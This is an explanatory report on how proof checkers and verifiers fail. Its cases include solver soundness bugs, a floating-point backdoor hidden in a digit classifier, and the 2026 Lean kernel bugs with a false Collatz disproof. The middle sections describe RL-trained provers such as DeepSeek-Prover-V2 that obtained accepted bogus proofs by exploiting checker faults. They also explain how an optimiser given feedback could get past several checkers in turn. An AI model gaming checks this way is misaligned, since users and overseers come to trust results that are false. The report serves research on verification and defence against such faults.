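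A wrong "unsatisfiable" answer is dangerous because many tools translate "this program can fail" into a formula and treat "unsatisfiable" as proof that the program cannot fail. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing also exposed several soundness bugs in major commercial equivalence checkers, which engineers use to approve chip designs.

A certificate is useful only if it applies to the problem the user posed. Philipp found that Sundance, a new SMT solver, ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions. When the only contradiction involved a withdrawn assumption, Sundance still returned "unsatisfiable" with a proof. A verified LRAT checker accepted the proof because it was valid for the problem with that assumption still included. To prevent this, the checker has to read the user's original input, not the solver's version of it.

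### Neural-network verifiers

A neural-network verifier tries to prove that a network behaves properly on every input in some range, for instance that no tiny change to a picture of a 7 makes the network classify it as a 1. Many verifiers use *branch and bound*, which estimates how large or small the output can get and splits the problem into cases if the estimate is too crude.

Suppose a network takes one input x between −1 and 2 and outputs h = 1 + ReLU(x) − x, where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. We want to prove that h is always positive. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, so bounding the terms separately only shows that h is between −1 and 4, which allows negative values. The verifier therefore splits the range of x. If x is at least 0, ReLU(x) equals x, so h is 1. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0, so h is 1 − x, which is greater than 1.

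In a large network, a heuristic chooses among thousands of possible splits. Any choice is sound in theory, because the cases still cover the whole range and the verifier must bound the output in each of them, but in practice verifiers have reported unsafe networks as safe.

At VNN-COMP 2023, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, Marabou reported that it had verified every instance of one benchmark. These results later turned out to be unsound because of how Marabou used an external solver. No other competitor had found a counterexample, so comparing answers could not reveal the error.

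Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a test for verifiers with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. This left 206 counterexamples that strong automated attacks could not find, so any verifier that declared one of these instances safe had to be wrong. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly declared 19 of the 20 instances that used vision transformers safe. Two other leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, gave false results for networks with average pooling, which replaces blocks of numbers with their averages. Both used a library that was written for blocks that never overlap and computed wrong bounds when they did. The library's developers have fixed the bug.

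Rounding causes a different problem. Computers store most network values as floating-point numbers with limited precision, so the result can depend on the format and the order of operations. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) took a handwritten-digit classifier, hid a neuron in it that computes this sum, and used the neuron's output to trigger a backdoor. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision.

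None of the tested verifiers reliably detected a backdoor set for a precision other than the verifier's own. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the verifiers try to prove a property of an ideal network that uses real numbers without rounding, while the network people run does round. Of the four conditions above, the one that fails is that the model must fit the system.

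Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that met the specification only approximately. One tool could then prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both might count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets the specification exactly when the organisers run the network. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10, but a tool that claims to have verified a property doesn't have to supply a proof, whereas the SAT Competition's main track requires one for an "unsatisfiable" answer.

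Some verifiers can produce proofs. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes certificates as trees that record every case split and include multipliers from Farkas' lemma to show that each final case is impossible. The tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and only some of Marabou's features support certificates. Marabou's built-in checker also uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect the check. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents an alternative checker with a formally verified core. This checker confirmed Marabou's proofs for 90 queries about a robot's navigation network, but took far longer than Marabou took to find them.

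Even a perfect checker for such proofs would not detect the backdoor of Szász and colleagues, because the proofs are about the ideal network. They suggest that to cover the deployed network, a verifier would have to reproduce its precision, its rounding and the exact order of its additions. That is feasible only if the order is fixed, and on parallel hardware the order can change from one run to the next.

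## When the checker has bugs

A checked proof is valid whatever the prover did, but only if the checker is sound. If the checker has a flaw, it may accept some text as a proof of a false statement, and the guarantee fails for any prover that writes that text. Since a contradiction implies every statement, one such flaw is often enough to "prove" anything. People who test checkers therefore look for a *proof of False*, where False is a statement that is false by definition and should have no proof.

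### Rare flaws and strong optimisers

For years this hardly mattered in practice. Joachim Breitner works on Lean at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops it. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he recalls that very few soundness bugs came to light before 2026. Flaws in a mature checker tend to lie in odd combinations of features that no mathematician would write, and an honest user who stumbled on one would probably notice that something was wrong.

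Training a prover to get its proofs accepted can make it much more likely to exploit a bug in the checker. Suppose a company trains a prover on problems so hard that an honest attempt succeeds one time in a thousand, and about one attempt in ten million triggers a flaw that makes the checker accept anything. Each round of training multiplies the relative frequency of each kind of attempt by the rate at which the checker accepts it. Attempts that trigger the flaw are always accepted, so the ratio of exploits to honest attempts grows a thousandfold per round, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, then to 1 in 10, then to 100 to 1. After three rounds, 99% of attempts exploit the flaw, and the success rate the company measures has risen from 0.1% to 99%.

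Real training is slower and messier than this, but it has the same tendency. The prover can learn to exploit the flaw without a description of it or any concept of cheating.

Even without training, the share of accepted proofs that are bogus rises with the difficulty of the problem. Suppose one attempt in a million triggers the flaw. If one attempt in a thousand finds a valid proof, about one accepted proof in a thousand is bogus. If only one attempt in a million finds a valid proof, half of the accepted proofs are bogus, and if the statement is false, all of them are. An accepted proof of a famous conjecture therefore deserves more suspicion than an accepted proof of a textbook exercise, even from the same prover and checker.

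Human readers used to provide a second check, but they can't keep up with the speed at which AI now writes proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to 500,000 lines. Anthropic's AI wrote its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

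### The kernel bugs of 2026

Models that write proofs are also good at finding bugs. In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search the kernels of several proof assistants, with hints from experts about where to look. It found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel, but it did find some in alternative checkers for Lean.

Lean's official kernel did not stay clean for long. The release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), Lean 4.32.2 (2026), Lean 4.33.0 (2026) and Lean 4.34.0 (2026) describe a run of soundness bugs. The main ones were these:

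| Release | Class of error | Found by | What still caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Missing check on one kind of definition | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | `comparator` |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Missing check inside nested data types | Ramana Kumar, with AI | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | Several more missing checks | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with an AI specialised in security | nanoda |
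| 4.34.0, 14 September | Equality test whose answers depended on earlier questions | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | nanoda |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | Failure to reject an expression the kernel could not classify | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | Overflowing counter in memory management | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Any checker that does not use Lean's runtime |

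Another patch, Lean 4.33.1 (2026), brought further kernel and runtime fixes on 21 August. (The *runtime* is the support code that every compiled Lean program needs.)

These bugs are triggered only by input that someone constructs on purpose, so they matter to people who check proofs from strangers or from AI, but hardly at all to a mathematician who checks honest work. Even against a hostile prover, `comparator` blocks many of them, because only the exported proof reaches the kernel. The August notes label five of the bugs they fix as soundness bugs. Only two of these could survive the export and fool a user who ran `comparator` with no additional checker.

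The bug in the equality test shows how a harmless weakness can become harmful. The test can miss that A equals C even after confirming that A equals B and B equals C. By itself, this only makes the kernel reject some valid proofs. But to save time, the kernel stored earlier results by grouping equal expressions, so it treated A and C as equal if it had already compared the other two pairs. Other parts of the kernel relied on getting the same result every time. With a suitable order of comparisons, they produced a rule that contradicted its own type. Lean's developers replaced the groups with a plain list of comparisons and their results.

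The overflow was in Lean's memory management. Lean counts how many places use a piece of data so that it knows when it can free the memory. With enough references the counter wrapped around, and Lean could free memory that was still in use. Someone could then use the corrupted memory to prove False, even if the kernel applied every rule correctly. By default, the September release also won't build with old versions of GMP, the library for big-integer arithmetic, because bugs in those versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

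Breitner also mentions a spike of bugs in proof assistants other than Lean, and Paulson notes earlier soundness bugs in Isabelle, as well as several in Rocq that came from how its kernel handled pattern matching in recursive functions. Bug totals are weak evidence of which system is safest, since nobody searched all the systems equally hard.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. It had no gaps marked with `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old copy of nanoda, a checker Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

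Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour and released it the same day.

De Moura explains how Lean's kernel and an old version of nanoda could both accept the same invalid proof. When Lean's kernel processed a certain kind of nested data type, it dropped part of the definition before checking it, so it missed any invalid expression there. nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug in the old version made it skip a name that it should have compared in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that Lean's kernel dropped.

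Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda already had a fix for it a week before Gopinathan's report, so users with the latest version were safe. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggests instead that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available. If that is right, bugs in different checkers will tend to surface at about the same time, because the same new models can find them.

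*Can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the disproof as a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses the verified proof assistant Candle. Kumar was not trying to pass off a false theorem, and the post adds that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see that it cheated.

Lean's elaborator would have rejected the bad definition if it had been written as ordinary source text, because the elaborator checks the part that the kernel skipped. The proof instead used *metaprogramming*, code that builds Lean expressions directly, to send the definition straight to the kernel. Some people therefore proposed restricting metaprogramming. De Moura calls this misguided, since an attacker could still write Lean's stored files by hand or modify its memory. The restriction would make attacks less convenient but leave the bug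 in the kernel.

### Faults that provers hit unasked

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a language model that writes proofs in Lean. It was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for output that passes a test. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists at least three of the model's accepted proofs that were not proofs. One was for a problem in miniF2F and two were for problems in PutnamBench, both collections of competition mathematics.

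The proofs relied on a fault in Lean's interface, not its kernel, in versions before 4.20. A tactic that searches the library for a useful theorem could leave a gap without triggering the usual warning, so Lean reported success even though the kernel had not accepted a complete proof.

Vamshi and Yang (2026) found more such cases while testing a new search method in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*. The method breaks a theorem into informal subgoals, has the prover write several complete proofs for each, and scores each subgoal partly by the share of proofs that compile. It then makes more attempts on the branches that scored well. They compared the method with simply sampling the same number of proofs.

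The smallest DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model, with 7 billion parameters, produced proofs on PutnamBench that compiled and did not contain the word `sorry` but still depended on the axiom behind `sorry`. With 32 attempts per problem, checking the axioms removed 4 proofs from plain sampling and 11 from the tree search. With 128 attempts, it removed 8 and 19.

More attempts produced more bogus proofs with both methods. The tree search also produced more of them than sampling did. The numbers are small, and Vamshi and Yang explicitly don't attribute the difference to the search, though it would fit the idea that a search guided by acceptance tends to move towards the checker's faults. Their results show that compiling a proof and scanning its text is not enough to rule out a bogus proof.

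These cases seem to contradict Breitner, who reported in December 2026 never having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. Breitner had seen only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. A year earlier, Rute (2025) had also written on Lean's online forum that AI exploitation of Lean's quirks was "rare so far".

Breitner can be right about agents that deliberately attack Lean, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues can also be right that accepted proofs exploited a fault. Breitner was discussing the worry that an agent might hunt for a bug in the kernel or another checker to avoid writing a real proof. The DeepSeek proofs exploited a fault in the interface, and nobody has evidence that the model was looking for one. A model that tries a library-search tactic often enough will sometimes trigger the fault, and if the resulting proof is rewarded,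 training makes the model try the tactic again.

A bogus proof is equally worthless to someone relying on the result whether an agent planned it or training happened to produce it. Breitner is well placed to hear about agents attacking the checker, so the observation is still good news about how often they do so today, but it is weaker evidence about what happens inside companies' training runs. The LessWrong post points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company's people found all their Lean bugs by looking for them, or whether some came up because a model in training had exploited them.

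Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that increases their reward. They recommend that companies use patched versions of Lean, inspect the axioms, and apply the strictest checks during training, not just when they publish results. If training never rewards bogus proofs, it won't teach the prover to produce them.

### Several checkers at once

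One way to guard against bugs in a checker is to run several checkers on each proof. If three checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, all three will accept only one bad proof in a billion.

Shared errors can invalidate this calculation. If one bad proof in 10,000 exploits an error that all three checkers share, the combined error rate is about 1 in 10,000, and adding a fourth checker with the same error won't lower it. Real checkers do share errors. lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its code for handling data types was ported from the official kernel, and in September nanoda accepted one of Selsam's false proofs.

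Selection is a problem even when the checkers' errors are independent. A prover that submits a billion random bad proofs has a 63% chance of getting at least one past all three checkers. A prover may need far fewer attempts if it receives feedback showing which checker rejected each proof. It can find a trick that gets past the first checker, keep that trick while it searches for one that gets past the second, and then do the same for the third. If each step takes about 1,000 attempts, the whole search takes about 3,000 instead of a billion.

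Tricks that fool different checkers can't always be combined, because a step that fools only the first checker makes the second reject the whole file. The attacker needs a faulty step that every checker accepts, or one in a place that one checker skips and another wrongly accepts, as in the Collatz case. Still, the one-in-a-billion figure describes accidental errors and doesn't apply to proofs that an optimiser selected because the checkers accepted them. Keeping one checker out of the training loop can preserve some of the independence, because the prover is never rewarded for fooling it.

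Lean makes it fairly easy to add checkers because it can export proof terms in a documented format. Its developers host the Lean Kernel Arena, a collection of checkers open to submissions from anyone. The Arena runs the checkers on the same test proofs, including false ones based on past exploits. According to Lean's own presentation of the project (2026), disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs "that neither would catch alone". By December the Arena had 36 checkers.

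That doesn't amount to 36 independent checks, because some checkers borrow from others and some don't handle the whole language. A checker in the Arena may accept a test, reject it or decline to answer. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* shows one checker declining many of the tests with awkward data types. Declining is safe because it doesn't approve anything false, but it leaves the user without a second check on the kind of definition that has caused trouble.

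Since Lean 4.35, users can run `lake check --paranoid`, which checks a project with four additional kernels. It also runs a version of the official kernel designed to stop if its memory is corrupted rather than return a wrong answer. De Moura concedes that this approach does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines of Lean. External checkers will need a more compact export format and a way to recheck only what has changed.

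### Checkers with a soundness proof

A checker is a program, so one can try to prove it sound. A correct proof covers every input, including inputs that an optimiser has selected. But such a proof always relies on assumptions, and existing verified checkers differ in which assumptions they make.

Candle is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a dialect of ML with a verified compiler. Kumar and colleagues proved in the proof assistant HOL4 that every theorem Candle produces is true, and the proof extends to the machine code. HOL Light has ten primitive rules, so they had much less to verify than they would have with a Lean kernel. Users must still trust the hardware, the assumption that a suitable universe of sets exists, and HOL4, which checked the proof. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people whose main concern is soundness, and calls Candle "the ultimate" choice.

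MetaRocq describes most of Rocq's logic inside Rocq and includes a type checker proved to follow this description. The proof assumes that every computation in the logic eventually stops. It also takes as given the test Rocq uses to make sure recursive functions terminate, and Paulson locates several of Rocq's past bugs close to this test. Users also have to trust Rocq's existing kernel, which checked the proof, and the tools that turn the type checker into a running program.

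lean4lean, by Mario Carneiro, combines a formal description of Lean's type theory with a checker that closely follows the official kernel. A proof about lean4lean would therefore be good evidence that the official kernel's methods are sound, although the official kernel is written in C++ and could still contain errors of its own. In August 2026 the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, which include the nested types behind the Collatz bug. De Moura believes that trying to finish this part would have exposed the bug. By December Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

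Because of the summer's bugs, Breitner did not want to wait. The first plan was a *verifying* checker, which justifies each of its steps as it runs, instead of a *verified* one, which comes with a single proof for all runs. Breitner had Claude modify nanoda to include a small LCF-style system for set theory, in which every Lean expression stands for a set. Whenever the checker simplified an expression, it had to prove that the old and new expressions stood for the same set. Whenever it decided that an expression had a certain type, it had to prove that the expression's set was a member of the type's set.

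After a few weeks this design worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, but it was too slow for practical use. The checker had to handle huge statements about sets and often had to repeat checks just to obtain facts its proofs needed. Breitner called this extra work the "certification tax" and gave up on the design. The work also produced a useful tool, `lean-inductive-models`, which rebuilds Lean's many kinds of data type from five basic ones and proves that the rebuilt versions obey the right rules. In September the tool caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent had written for the bug in the equality test.

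Claude then wrote a verified checker, con-leche, and its proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In this model, a proposition stands for a set, its proofs stand for members of that set, and False stands for the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel. It later checked the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

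Anyone relying on con-leche has to trust three things separately. One is the consistency of the set theory behind the model, which the proof about con-leche assumes. Any such proof needs an assumption of this kind, for reasons that go back to Gödel. Another is the official Lean kernel, which checked the proof. This is somewhat circular, since con-leche was written because of bugs in the official kernel. But a kernel bug would matter only if it affected that particular proof, and people can also run the proof through other checkers.

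The last part is Lean's compiler and runtime, which turn con-leche into a running program. The proof is about con-leche's definition in Lean, so it does not cover them. For example, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, found by fuzzing a formally verified Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The overflowing counter from September was in the same layer.

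For this reason Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. The translation, con-ron, comes with a proof that it follows con-leche's method. Breitner obtained this proof with Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean. Con-ron does not depend on Lean's runtime, but its users must trust Aeneas and the Rust compiler. De Moura argues that the two compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug, so a proof that passes both checkers is well protected against compiler bugs. Using both checkers does not protect against a mistake in the consistency theorem, because con-ron relies on con-leche's proof.

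### What critics and defenders make of the bugs

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have argued since the 1970s that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading, criticising and reusing it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) take the summer's bugs as confirmation. They argue that formal verification only moves trust from the mathematician to a stack of software that no one can fully inspect. They warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one undetected false lemma enters a shared library and makes every later proof that uses it worthless.

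They are right that we always have to trust something, as the list of things con-leche relies on shows. But some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They blame "shared architectural blind spots" for nanoda's failure in the Collatz case, whereas de Moura traces it to two unrelated bugs, one of which already had a fix. The September bug that nanoda shared would have been a better example. They also cite OpenAI's withdrawal of several papers from its release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), three papers from that release were retracted over a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code.

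The collapse they describe could happen, but it would be easier to repair than they imply. When someone fixes a kernel bug, users can run every stored proof through the new version, and any proof that depended on the bug will fail. At con-leche's speed, rechecking all of Mathlib takes less than two minutes. Mathematicians who discover an error in a published paper have no comparably quick way to find every later paper that relied on it. Rechecking only helps after someone has found the bug, so the risk remains until then.

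The bugs found after the Collatz affair partly support both sides of Paulson's dispute with de Moura over kernel design. Nanoda caught most of them, so a second checker was worth having. But some were again in Lean's handling of data types, which Paulson would keep out of the kernel.

De Moura stresses that the Collatz bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Breitner likewise thinks critics have exaggerated their doubts about the theory of nested data types, which always seemed plausible, while the code for it involves intricate bookkeeping. A flaw in the logic would affect every correct checker, and only changing the rules would fix it, whereas another checker can catch a programming mistake and a verified checker can rule it out.

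Xena, a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, argues that a Lean check of AI-generated code is informative, but only after some further tests. In November, nobody had yet done those tests systematically for OpenAI's release. The blog rejects both the view that a paper with Lean code must be correct and the view that soundness bugs and cheating AIs make a Lean check nearly worthless.

Max and Thomas, who wrote the LessWrong post, have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will escape notice. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof passes `comparator` and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it publicly, but it takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that it is flawed. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement. Max expects reinforcement learning to produce provers that cheat, and doubts that reviewers will catch every trick.

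Thomas, who reviews Lean metaprograms professionally, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but is betting that the community will spot a false proof in time. Anything that passes `comparator` must go through an exported file that cannot run code, and experts can load that file into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many ways. In the Collatz case, Lean rejected the suspicious definition as soon as it was written out as ordinary source text.

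## What a proof system cannot prove about itself

Con-leche's soundness proof needs its assumption about set theory because of a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem limits what a formal system can prove about itself, however good its checker's code is.

A sound checker guarantees that the theorems it accepts are true only if the theory it implements is also sound, meaning that everything the theory derives is true. Either can be unsound while the other is sound.

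Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* gives an example of a faulty checker for a good theory. In some old versions of HOL, functions that carried out logical operations failed to rename variables. The statement "for every x there is a number y different from x" is true, and the logic allows us to substitute any number for x. But if we substitute y for x without first renaming the y already there, we get the false statement "there is a number y different from y". HOL's logic forbids this step, so the error was only in the program.

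One example of a faulty theory is ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, the new axiom is false, but Gödel's theorem implies that the enlarged theory is still consistent. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, remark that a proof in this theory would hardly persuade anyone that a statement is true. A perfect checker would still accept the proof, and nobody could expose the problem by deriving a contradiction.

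### What Lean's logic assumes

Lean's core rules don't cover all ordinary mathematical reasoning. They cannot cancel a double negation, for example. *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) lists three standard axioms that fill the gap:

- *Propositional extensionality* makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- *Choice* takes the bare fact that a type has a member and returns a member.
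- *Quotient soundness* applies when we treat related objects as the same, as a clock does with 1 o'clock and 13 o'clock. It makes related objects equal in the resulting type.

Lean uses the axiom of choice to prove that every statement is either true or false, so a great many proofs depend on the axiom even if they don't involve choosing anything.

Benjamin Werner in 1997 and Mario Carneiro in 2019 compared the strength of this logic with that of set theory. Their comparisons use *inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations, such as collecting all the subsets of a set. ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics, cannot prove that any exist. Lean sorts its types into infinitely many levels, and a set-theoretic model needs more inaccessible cardinals for proofs that use higher levels, but any single proof uses only finitely many levels.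 Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ZFC remains consistent when we add, for every number n, an axiom that at least n inaccessible cardinals exist. A Lean user therefore relies on somewhat more than ZFC.

### When consistency is enough

The consistency of the theory is all we need to trust its proofs of arithmetic statements of the form "every number passes some mechanical check". Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form.

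Suppose a theory T can carry out any finite calculation, and T proves that every number passes the check. If this theorem were false, some number k would fail. Checking k is a finite calculation, so T would also prove that k fails. But the theorem implies that k passes, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the theorem is true, even if other theorems of T are false.

The argument fails for statements that something exists. ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" proves that a derivation of a contradiction from ZFC exists. If there is no such derivation, no finite calculation refutes the claim, because it would have to rule out infinitely many candidates.

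The twin prime conjecture, that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2, mixes both forms. Even somebody certain that Lean's logic is consistent would need a further reason to believe a Lean proof of the conjecture. Bresolin and Mamino supply one by proving that a sentence about numbers and sets of numbers has a proof in Lean's logic exactly if it has one in ZFC with the added inaccessible cardinals. A mathematician who accepts those axioms should therefore accept what Lean proves about twin primes. Their theorem covers a large part of everyday mathematics, though not statements about all functions from the real numbers to the real numbers.

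All of this assumes that the theory is fixed in advance. Kang and Kim point out that if we could choose the system after seeing the statement, we could always choose one that derives it. A prover allowed to add axioms could add the statement it has to prove.

### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose derivations a program can recognise. A derivation is a finite text, so a number can encode it, and T can express facts about its own derivations as facts about numbers. Prov(P) is the arithmetical sentence meaning that P has a derivation in T.

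> **Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.** If T is consistent, T does not prove "not Prov(0 = 1)".

A system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, in which case it can prove everything. A proof of its own consistency would therefore show that the system is inconsistent.

> **Löb's theorem.** If T proves "if Prov(P), then P", then T proves P.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts this in terms of trust: a proof system can trust itself about a statement only if it can already prove the statement. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses the Riemann hypothesis, which was open at the time, as an example. If a system could prove the seemingly harmless claim that if the hypothesis is provable, it is true, then the system could also prove the hypothesis itself. This would have been disastrous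 had the hypothesis been false.

The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Gödel's methods let us construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if Prov(L), then P". Suppose that T proves "if Prov(P), then P". Then:

1. T proves that if L has a derivation, so does "if Prov(L), then P", because the two are equivalent.
2. T proves that if L has a derivation, so does Prov(L), because checking a derivation is a calculation that T can carry out.
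3. By modus ponens, T proves "if Prov(L), then Prov(P)".
4. Together with our supposition, this gives "if Prov(L), then P".
5. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L. Since L now has a derivation, T also proves Prov(L).
6. From lines 4 and 5, T proves P.

Gödel's theorem follows if we take "0 = 1" for P. A system that proved "not Prov(0 = 1)" would also prove "if Prov(0 = 1), then 0 = 1", because it has proved the "if" part false. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1.

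A consistent T therefore cannot prove "if Prov(P), then P" for every statement P, since it would then prove every P. T may well prove that a particular checker accepts only derivations in T, because that is an ordinary fact about a program, but it cannot prove that every statement with a derivation in T is true.

ZFC comes close to proving its own consistency. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that ZFC can prove that every finite set of its axioms has a consistency proof in ZFC. Any derivation of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so ZFC could prove its own consistency if it could infer that a finite set of axioms is consistent from the fact that ZFC proves it is. It has no general way to make that inference.

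### Harrison's verification of HOL Light

People can still prove a system sound by working in a stronger one. In 2006 Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own kernel, which is about 400 lines of code. Gödel's theorem rules out a proof in HOL that HOL is consistent, so Harrison proved two related results. He proved in full HOL that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent, and he proved that full HOL is consistent by adding one extra axiom.

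The axiom of infinity makes HOL's basic type of individuals infinite. Without this axiom, we can interpret that type as a set with one element and the type of truth values as a set with two. HOL builds its other types as functions from one type to another, so they are finite too, and any infinite set is large enough to contain them all. Full HOL has infinite sets, so Harrison could define this interpretation inside it. He then proved by induction over the ten rules that everything HOL derives without the axiom is true in the interpretation. Some statements are false there, so HOL without the axiom does not derive everything and must be consistent.

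The axiom of infinity requires the individuals to form an infinite set, such as the natural numbers. Other types need the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any one set is large enough to contain all these sets, so Harrison added an axiom that provides one. Ordinary set theory proves this axiom, so few mathematicians would object to it.

Neither of these results is about exactly the system that proves it, and Harrison concedes that one could call them pointless for that reason. A proof about the weaker system is still good evidence that the code for renaming variables is right, because a renaming bug leads to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. Nearly all the implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives had involved renaming variables.

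A bug in HOL Light might have let through an invalid proof of HOL Light's own correctness. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had encountered anywhere else would affect this particular proof. HOL Light could also export the proof for Isabelle to check.

Harrison's proof left out the rules for definitions, which contained early HOL's logical error, the hidden type variable in a constant's definition. Harrison also had to describe the program by hand in HOL, and his description did not capture everything about OCaml. For example, OCaml programs could alter a string after creating it, which weakened the protection around the kernel's data. *HOL with Definitions*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, extended the proof to definitions and to a verified implementation in CakeML.

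Similar results exist for type theory. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) shows that a type theory close to Lean's, with excluded middle (the law that every statement is true or false) but no axiom of choice, proves the consistency of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. Each such proof relies on a stronger system, and proving that system sound requires one stronger still. At some point people have to accept a system for other reasons, such as long experience with it or a clear picture of what its axioms describe.

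### Adding verified procedures

Changing a checker is riskier than retraining a prover, but engineers can do it safely if they first prove the change correct.

Martin Davis and Jacob Schwartz proposed in the late 1970s that a proof checker could adopt a new rule once someone had justified it using the old ones. Robert Boyer and J Moore built a version of this into their prover in 1981. A user might write a function that cancels terms appearing on both sides of an equation, so that a + b + c = b + d becomes a + c = d. The user proves that, for every possible input, the new equation is equivalent to the old one. After that, the prover can run the function directly instead of deriving each cancellation from basic rules. This is an example of *reflection*, in which a system reasons about its own expressions or proofs.

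Users can add a function to a proof system after proving it correct in that system. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the proof covers only one function and a limited class of expressions. If the original system is sound, the theorem about the function is true, and the function cannot introduce a falsehood.

Consistency alone would not always be enough. Suppose a checker adopts any procedure once someone proves that everything the procedure accepts has a derivation. The theory consisting of ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent proves that every statement has a derivation in that theory. A checker for it would therefore adopt a procedure that accepts everything, making a consistent system inconsistent.

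In a 1995 survey, Harrison argued that nobody had yet shown that LCF-style proving was too slow or that reflection was useful in practice. Reflection has since found practical uses. For example, Malecha, Chlipala and colleagues (2013) used it in *MirrorShard* to build program-verification procedures in Coq. Each procedure has a soundness proof, so it doesn't have to generate a new proof every time it runs. Users can also extend the procedures with their own verified hints.

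*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies the same approach to programs that rewrite themselves. A person, a search procedure or a language model proposes a change along with a proof, and a small trusted "gate" checks the proof before the change takes effect. In Amin's example, the program is an interpreter for a small programming language, and the gate requires a Lean proof that the change preserves existing behaviour. The gate accepts a change that lets a number be applied to other numbers, so that "(2 3 4)" evaluates to 24 and "(+ 1 2)" still evaluates to 3. It rejects a change that would double every numeric result, because no valid proof exists. The gate's rules can also change, but only if another gate one level up accepts the change.

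### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

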